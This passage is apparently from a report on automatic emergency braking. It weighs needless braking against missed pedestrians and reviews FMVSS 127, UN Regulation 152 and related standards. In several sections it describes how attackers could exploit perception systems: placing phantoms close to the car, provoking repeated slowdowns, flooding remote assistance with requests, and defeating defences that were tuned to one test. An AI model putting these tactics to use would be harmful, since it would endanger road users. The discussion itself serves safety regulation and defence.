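Toyota sells a similar system, Proactive Driving Assist, which it describes as providing "gentle braking" for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles ahead (Toyota, 2024). According to the owner's manual page *PDA (Proactive driving assist)*, the system brakes for a person crossing the road when the car is traveling at about 20 to 35 mph. The braking ends if the driver presses either pedal or the system determines that the person has moved away. It also ends when the car slows to about 9 mph, so this function does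 not bring the car to a stop.

The manual warns that the system may not work properly when "patterns or a painting" ahead look like an object it detects. An anamorphic road picture fits that description well, though the likely result here is a gentle slowdown. No published study appears to have tested whether the feature prevents crashes.

The Tesla record is still the best field evidence that mild false braking does little harm. It includes no known crash, but the drivers of those cars could override the braking.

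A comparison using real near-crashes illustrates the benefit of early braking. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) took 38 recorded cases in which another vehicle cut in front of a car, removed the human driver's braking, and let two computer models of a careful driver brake instead. With no braking at all, 24 of the cases would have ended in a crash.

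| Model | How it brakes | Crashes | Median start of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 7.6 m/s², once the time to collision is below 2 seconds | 3 | 0.5 seconds after the human |
| Graded | Up to 4 m/s² in proportion to the risk, and up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent | 0 | 0.7 seconds before the human |

The graded model started braking earlier, so it avoided every crash while using weaker maximum braking. It was also oversensitive. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Some of the graded model's advantage comes from predicting the other vehicle's path, whereas the all-or-nothing model brakes only after the vehicle has moved a fixed distance sideways and a fixed reaction time has passed. The comparison therefore supports early, graded braking but does not isolate the effect of grading.

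The graded model's designers reached a similar conclusion in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They found that anticipating risk and braking comfortably reduced the number of motorway situations in which a crash was unavoidable.

### Slowing down for what the car cannot see

A car can also slow down before it detects anything, where a parked van or a hilltop might hide someone. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s as its view of the road ahead shrank from 50 metres to 15. With a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car needs 22.4 metres to stop from 14 m/s, so it has to slow to about 11.3 m/s (41 km/h) to be able to stop within 15 metres.

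They compared three planners:

- One considered only visible objects. It kept its speed and could not stop in time when a stationary vehicle appeared beyond the crest.
- Another used the same planner with a safety filter, which takes over when a hidden vehicle would make the plan unsafe. The filter ordered emergency braking after two seconds, even when the road was empty. The car then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again.
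- Their own planner looked for a smooth trajectory that would work well on an empty road but always left room to stop. It slowed down early, and the filter never had to intervene.

The safety filter braked hard and needlessly on an empty road, even without a detection error. Planning ahead removed this braking while keeping the ability to stop. However, the result comes from a single simulated situation with a hidden vehicle, and the planner assumed that the sensors correctly detected everything in view. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating the edge of the visible area as hidden too, to allow for imperfect sensors.

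Simulations with pedestrians support the same conclusion. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), adding a safety layer that acts before AEB halved the use of the emergency brake, while the average distance to the nearest pedestrian stayed about the same.

Slowing down everywhere would make trips much longer. *Vision Zero* calculates that cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h increases travel time by 66%. A planner therefore has to work out where hidden people matter. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a method that adds hypothetical objects to the planner's picture of the road and finds the places where one would change the car's action. The software then examines those parts of the camera image in high resolution. On 155 simulated routes, the method caused fewer unnecessary hard-braking events and missed fewer situations that required braking than any of the three alternatives. The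 gain came from the extra checking, not from a stricter or looser threshold.

Planners can also account for uncertainty about objects they do detect. In *Driving Through Ghosts* (2020), a driving program trained by imitation received a confidence value with each detection. In one example, it ignored a false positive and shortly afterwards stopped for a real object. The method assumes that low-confidence detections are wrong more often, and its designers exclude unfamiliar cases where this does not hold. Those cases include phantoms that a detector reports with high confidence.

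### Phantoms that appear too late to check

Graded braking requires enough distance between the car and the object. The next table shows how long a car at 50 km/h can keep checking an object before it must brake at 8 m/s² to stop in time.

| Distance at which the object first appears | Time to check at full speed | Time to check while braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.3 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
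| 20 m | 0.57 seconds | 0.81 seconds |
| 15 m | 0.21 seconds | 0.29 seconds |
| 12 m | None | None |

At 15 metres, the mild braking adds less than a tenth of a second. An attacker who knows this can make the phantom appear close to the car, as the anamorphic picture did within about 10 metres. Waiting would be dangerous if the object were a real pedestrian, so the planner brakes hard on whatever evidence it has.

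*OnCue* (2026), a program that generates simulated encounters with hidden road users, gave planners one, two or three seconds to respond in otherwise identical situations. One planner, PDM-Closed, had far fewer collisions when it had more time.

Slowing down in advance can give the car time to check whether an object is real. At 30 km/h, a car can stop in 4.3 metres, so an object that appears 15 metres ahead leaves 1.3 seconds for the check, instead of 0.2 seconds at the higher speed. If the car still brakes hard for a phantom, it does so from a lower speed. But this works only where the planner is designed to slow the car because people could be hidden from view. On an open road with no parked vehicles, the car would not slow down before the phantom appears.

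### Provoking slowdowns again and again

A car that slows down when it estimates a 0.1% probability of an obstacle will react to very crude phantoms. Each slowdown does little harm, but an attacker can cause many. If the car slows by 1 m/s ten times without regaining speed in between, it drops from 50 to 14 km/h.

A planner could limit how much the car slows down in response to weak evidence. An attacker might then trigger enough braking to reach that limit just before a place where people cross, and the car would no longer slow down for weak evidence of a real pedestrian. A limit on jerk has fewer drawbacks, and in simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues it stopped most of the oscillation caused by flickering detections.

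Repeated false slowdowns may also lead drivers to switch the system off. Toyota allows this with Proactive Driving Assist, and Mobileye's proposal also includes an off switch. Once switched off, the system no longer protects real pedestrians. Manufacturers therefore need to account for mild false positives even if none of them causes a crash.

### Getting a stopped car moving again

A driverless car that has stopped for a lasting phantom, such as a reflection in a mirror, has no driver to press the accelerator, so it needs its own way to resume. It often sends a request for a remote worker to confirm what is there.

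Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on 20 December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times and that stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a 911 dispatcher spending 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

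Nobody attacked the cars, but phantoms could overload remote assistance in the same way. Suppose a company has 30 remote workers and each request takes two minutes, so together they can handle 15 requests a minute. If phantoms around the city make 20 cars a minute request help, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and clearing them takes another 20 minutes even if the phantoms disappear. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders cannot calculate its limit.

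More workers would raise the limit, and each might be able to handle several cars. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, found that people could manage more than one request at a time, within limits. Software such as *FleetAgent* (2026) is designed to identify the cars that most need attention. The order in which workers help the cars matters because stopped robotaxis can block one another, as Stanford CIS observed during the power cut.

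Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively and make fewer requests. A company could do something similar for phantoms. Once a remote worker had identified a picture on a billboard as false, the company could alert every car nearby. But if it instructed cars to ignore pedestrians at that spot, they might also ignore a real one. It would be safer to identify only the picture and have the cars keep checking the road themselves.

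A stopped car could also check a suspected phantom by creeping towards it. At 5 km/h, the car can brake to a standstill in about 12 centimetres, plus 70 centimetres if it takes half a second to react. As it approaches, it could watch whether the object changes, as a mirror's reflection should when the viewing angle changes. If the car keeps a smaller buffer at low speed, it could also pass closer to a harmless box.

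Creeping is safe only if nobody is already touching the car or underneath it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a review of incidents involving stopped driverless cars, includes a case in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first. A car therefore has to check the space right around it before it moves off, because its forward-facing sensors may not reach there.

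## What do the rules require, and how could tolerances for both errors be written?

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks in the United States. It sets limits on both errors, testing whether a car brakes for real hazards and whether it brakes for harmless objects. None of the tests includes an attacker.

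### No contact, and less than 0.25 g

In the collision tests, the car must not touch a dummy vehicle or a dummy pedestrian. The rule in the eCFR sets a range of speeds for most tests, and NHTSA can pick any speed in the range.

| Hazard | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 10 to 80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle ahead that brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
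| Adult crossing from the right | 10 to 60 km/h | Day and night |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10 to 55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult walking along the road ahead | 10 to 65 km/h | Day and night |

There are two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches at road works. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any deceleration from the driver's braking.

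Consumer Reports asked for a limit of zero, because passengers notice braking of 0.25 g and it might confuse the driver. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives two reasons for allowing some braking. Mild braking is hard to distinguish from the effects of wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and it is unlikely to cause a crash.

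The limit applies to peak deceleration, not to how long the braking lasts. A car that braked at 0.24 g for two seconds would lose about 17 km/h and still meet the limit. Tesla owners reported some phantom braking that was milder than this, since losing 10 mph over three seconds takes only 0.15 g.

The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific false-activation test. Other companies doubted that two test situations could represent real driving. NHTSA agreed that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" and described them as a baseline that stops known problems from coming back. It expects manufacturers to prevent other false activations, and it can treat excessive false braking as a safety defect.

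The test track is also much simpler than a street. The weather is dry and clear, and nothing apart from the test objects may stand within 7.4 metres of the car's path. The cardboard box and trash can that made Autoware command a stop could not appear in such a test.

### Does a ban on contact cause more false stops?

Several manufacturers warned NHTSA that the collision tests would make false braking worse. To avoid all contact at high speed, a car has to start braking while the object is still far away and the evidence is weaker. Honda argued that current systems would have to brake with "significantly reduced recognition reliability". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade group, proposed a compromise for the pedestrian tests in which cars would have to avoid contact at up to 30 km/h. At higher speeds, contact with the dummy would be allowed at impact speeds of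 up to 25 km/h. The group estimated that this would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10% and leave more time to confirm the hazard.

NHTSA rejected the compromise because it considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed. It also did not expect a well-designed system to brake falsely, and told manufacturers with poor systems to match the better ones.

Honda's argument holds for a given detector, but NHTSA was counting on better detectors and extra sensors. The agency had some evidence that cars could pass the collision tests. At least one of the six model year 2023 cars it tested met every pedestrian requirement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) told the agency that 33 of 194 systems (17%) avoided the dummy in all of the institute's daytime tests, and 12 of 114 (11%) did so in all of its night tests.

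These results do not settle the argument, because cars that avoid every dummy may also brake for shadows. To check whether they do, NHTSA would need the same cars' false-braking rates in ordinary traffic.

A pass is also weak evidence of a low miss rate. NHTSA's older consumer tests required success in five of seven runs, whereas FMVSS 127 allows no failures. Even under the stricter rule, a car that hit the dummy in one run out of 20 would pass a single run 95% of the time and ten runs in a row 60% of the time.

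### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers would have until September 2032. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

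NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The agency had largely dismissed this concern in 2024, so the request reopens the question of whether the collision tests lead to more false stops. But the test results it gave as a reason for the delay are about failures to avoid a collision, not needless braking. The public has 60 days to respond once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

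The manufacturers had been fighting the rule for two years. In January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review it, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reconsidered the rule. The Alliance's president had predicted that the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

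Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the extension an unnecessary delay that puts road users at risk. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), she points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that manufacturers had more than five years to prepare. She also finds it hard to reconcile the delay with the government's efforts to deploy automated vehicles faster, since they rely on automatic braking.

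The 90% figure is weak support for the earlier deadline, because it includes systems that would fail the new tests. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that manufacturers have met the last part of a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all light vehicles. According to NHTSA, the highest test speed under that promise was 40 km/h, half the speed FMVSS 127 requires for tests with a stationary vehicle ahead and no braking by the driver. Chase's argument about the harm from waiting is stronger, because NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or reduce more than 24,000 injuries.

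### False reactions under UN Regulation 152

Many other countries base their AEB rules on UN Regulation 152. India's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (AISC, 2026), for example, refers to it and has its own appendix of false-reaction scenarios. The UN regulation is more lenient about collisions than FMVSS 127, because it permits some low-speed contact and lets a manufacturer repeat a failed run.

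According to its introduction, false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. It sets no numerical limit, but it reflects the risk that false positives can lead to missed pedestrians, because a system that is switched off cannot brake for them.

The regulation's first false-reaction scenarios came from a rule for heavy vehicles on highways. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, nobody had checked whether these scenarios suited cars in cities, and Japan began research to replace them. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020) revised the scenarios and took effect in September 2021. The scenarios now include turns and curved roads, where an object may be straight ahead of the car but outside its path. The manufacturer must explain how its system avoids false reactions in these situations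 and supply evidence, which can come from simulations.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision tests | No contact | Some contact allowed at low speed |
| Failed runs | Not allowed | May be repeated |
| False-braking situations | Steel plate; gap between two vehicles | Several, including turns and curves |
| Proof | Measured braking below 0.25 g | Manufacturer's explanation and evidence |
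| Attacker | None | None |

The UN approach covers more of the situations in which cars brake unnecessarily, but it depends on the judgement of whoever assesses the evidence. The US limit is easy to check but applies to only two situations. Porsche asked NHTSA to adopt the UN scenarios. The agency agreed that turns and curves were relevant but kept its own tests, saying that no regulation can test everything.

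The UN rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations endorsed a new working group on AEB in March 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes a proposal to add special provisions for vehicles with automated driving systems.

### When the shadow is an attack

FMVSS 127 and Regulation 152 set tests for finished cars. Other standards govern how manufacturers find and reduce risks during development, and they treat accidents and attacks separately.

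ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's design or sensors are inadequate for the situation. A detector that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian is a typical case. The manufacturer looks for conditions that trigger such mistakes, decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, and gathers evidence that the vehicle stays within that limit. ISO 26262 covers broken components, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

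ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers those threats. The manufacturer lists what an attacker might target, then rates the harm and feasibility of each attack. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment an attacker needs, and on how long the opportunity lasts. Projecting an image of a pedestrian would rate as highly feasible on most of these factors.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling vehicles in countries that apply it. An authority must certify the manufacturer's system for managing cyber risks and approve each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must test its protections, watch for attacks on vehicles in use, and be able to supply data for analysing those attacks.

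None of the three sets a numerical limit on missed pedestrians or false stops, and none requires the manufacturer to set the two limits together. A company could therefore assign them to different teams. The safety team, following ISO 21448, might want to lower the braking threshold to miss fewer pedestrians, while the security team, following ISO/SAE 21434, might want to raise it so that fewer phantoms trigger braking. Each team could document its own analysis properly without checking how its choice affects the other team's analysis.

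Regulation 155 also may not cover every phantom. Its list of example threats includes false satellite-positioning signals and false messages from other vehicles. A picture painted on the road only reflects light, as any object does, so a manufacturer could argue that it is not a cyberattack. But being fooled by the picture is hardly an ordinary limitation under ISO 21448 either, because somebody designed it to fool the car.

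NHTSA considered replacing the two track tests for false braking with this kind of paperwork. Manufacturers would have kept records showing that they had followed standards such as ISO 21448. Volkswagen supported the idea because it thought development was the best stage to prevent false positives. Fiat Chrysler argued that a federal standard should judge the finished vehicle by objective criteria, regardless of how it was developed. NHTSA kept the tests but noted that it could still ask for such records during an investigation.

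Another option was to require cars to record every AEB activation that cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. This would have helped investigators tell phantoms from ordinary errors. Volkswagen objected that judging whether the braking was justified would usually require camera images, which most of its current vehicles could not store. NHTSA left the idea out of the standard and may return to it when it updates its rules on crash recorders.

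### A requirement with two limits

A rule that limits both errors would have to apply both limits to the same car with the same software and settings. Otherwise a manufacturer could pass the pedestrian tests with a low threshold and the phantom tests with a high one. The rule would also have to specify the attacker's capabilities, since no car can resist somebody with unlimited time and equipment.

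The following example uses invented limits for a car on a city street.

| Part of the requirement | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's equipment | A portable projector, a roadside screen or printed material | Testers use the same equipment |
| Attacker's access | One week with an identical car, but no access to its software | Testers get the same week |
| Road and speed | Dry city street, day and night, 50 km/h, with a car 1.5 seconds behind | Closed track with a soft dummy vehicle behind |
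| Unnecessary speed loss | More than 2 m/s in no more than 20% of phantom attempts | 60 attempts, of which at most 6 exceed 2 m/s |
| Misses during an attack | The car hits no more than 2.5% of pedestrians whom an attacker tries to hide | 120 attempts with a dummy and no contact |
| Misses without an attack | The car hits no more than 0.1% of pedestrians | 3,000 runs with no contact, mostly in simulation |

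Losing 2 m/s slows the car from 50 to about 43 km/h. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, a driver 21 metres behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react gets about 2 metres closer. Limiting the speed loss also limits how long a car can brake mildly, which FMVSS 127 does not.

Under the 3/n rule applied earlier to the Tesla record, a car needs 120 error-free runs to show that it meets a limit of 2.5%, and 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. For the phantom limit, the test allows 6 large speed losses in 60 attempts instead of 12, because a car with a true rate of 20% would have 6 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

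Three thousand track runs would be impractical, so testers would have to simulate most of them. They would also need to check the simulator, for example by comparing its results with those of a few hundred track runs. Results from simulated cameras would be especially doubtful for night and rain conditions, in which detectors perform worst.

The last row of the table is there because a manufacturer might otherwise meet the attack limits by making its cars more dangerous to ordinary pedestrians. For example, a car that resists phantoms by failing to respond to people in dark clothing could pass every phantom test.

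### Dividing the limits between perception and planner

The regulator needs to test only the whole car, but the manufacturer has to give each engineering team its own targets. Suppose a needless hard stop does 1 unit of harm and hitting a pedestrian does 10, the ratio in the earlier minimax example. The manufacturer caps the average harm from any attack of the specified kind at 0.25 units per attempt.

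The perception team, which is responsible for the sensors and the detector, must meet two limits. A phantom may produce evidence strong enough for a hard stop in at most 20% of attempts. An attacker trying to hide a real pedestrian may keep the evidence below that level in at most 2.5% of attempts.

The planning team receives a limit on graded braking. When the evidence is weak, the car may brake at no more than 2 m/s² for one second. Suppose that a needless slowdown of this kind does 0.05 units of harm. If every phantom that fails to cause a hard stop still causes a slowdown, the average harm from injection is

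0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24.

For hiding, the manufacturer should assume that mild braking does not help the pedestrian, because a good attack may leave no evidence at all. The average harm is then

0.025 × 10 = 0.25.

Both results are within the limit of 0.25. Now suppose that a regulator, or the company's own safety team, demands that hiding attacks succeed in only 1% of attempts. The perception team lowers the threshold for strong evidence and meets the new target. But phantoms now produce strong evidence in 35% of attempts, and the harm from injection rises to

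0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.38.

The car is now safer against hiding attacks, but it breaks both the 20% phantom limit and the overall harm limit. The planning team cannot fix this by making the car react less to weak evidence, because the hard stops alone would do 0.35 units of harm even if the car ignored weak evidence completely.

| Design | Injection success | Hiding success | Harm from injection | Harm from hiding | Within 0.25? |
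|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 20% | 2.5% | 0.24 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Harder braking on weak evidence (0.10 units) | 20% | 2.5% | 0.28 | 0.25 | No |
| Lower threshold for strong evidence | 35% | 1% | 0.38 | 0.10 | No |
| Lower threshold and a check for phantoms | 17.5% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.20 | Yes |

The planning team needs its own limit because, as the second row shows, the total can exceed the limit even when the detector is unchanged. Stronger braking on weak evidence doubles the harm of each needless slowdown.

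In the last row, the company adds a check that catches half of the phantoms and wrongly rejects one real pedestrian in 100. Both attacks now do less harm than in the original design, but hiding succeeds in 2% of attempts, so the car still fails the new 1% target. To meet it, the company would need a better detector or a check that rejects fewer real people. If the regulator wants to reduce the harm from the worst attack, it might do better to accept the 2% rate.

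The manufacturer would need separate limits for fast roads and close traffic, where a false stop does more harm.

### Unknown attack rates and attackers who adapt

Nobody knows how often attackers will try to stop or deceive cars. The limits in the example apply to each attempt, so they do not depend on the attack rate. But the rate does affect whether a phantom limit is worth having if it makes the car drive worse in ordinary traffic.

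Suppose a manufacturer raises the threshold again to bring the success rate of phantom attacks from 35% back to 20%. This prevents about 0.14 units of harm per phantom attempt. If the car also hits one more pedestrian in every 100,000 ordinary encounters, the change adds 0.0001 units of harm per ordinary encounter. It therefore reduces total harm only if more than about one encounter in 1,400 is a phantom attack. If attacks are rarer than that, the limit on ordinary misses would not prevent the harmful change, because 3,000 runs are far too few to detect one extra collision in 100,000. A regulator would have to compare the detector's scores on large collections of recorded pedestrians before and after the change.

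Another weakness of a fixed phantom test is that a manufacturer could train its detector to reject the projected figure used in the test, and an attacker could then use a different one. Even defences that weren't built just to pass a test do worse against someone who has studied them. The mirror filter MirrorGuard, for example, did worse when its developers made the phantom brighter.

The example therefore specifies the attacker's equipment and time instead of a particular image, and lets testers design their own phantoms. They would have to repeat the test after major software updates, since an update can change the detector. A pass would still show only that these testers failed within a week.

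Such a test would be hard to fit into US law. NHTSA's governing statute requires safety standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". Manufacturers certify their own cars, so they need to know in advance what counts as a pass. If one team of testers can fool a car and another cannot, the result depends on the testers as well as the car. Regulation 155 may suit the test better, because under it an authority already judges the manufacturer's evidence before approving a vehicle. In the US, NHTSA could keep fixed phantom tests as a minimum, as it does with the steel plate, and investigate cars that later prove easy to stop with phantoms.

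Publishing the limits might also help attackers. Someone who reads that a phantom is allowed to work in up to 20% of attempts learns that it is worth trying several times. But the limits do not reveal the car's braking threshold or the pictures that fool it, and an attacker who can buy or rent the car can learn more by testing it. Regulators could publish the limits and whether each car passed, but withhold the successful phantoms until the manufacturer has fixed the weakness. Security researchers often withhold details of software flaws until they are fixed. If the limits were secret too, outsiders could not check whether a manufacturer had reduced one error by increasing the other.
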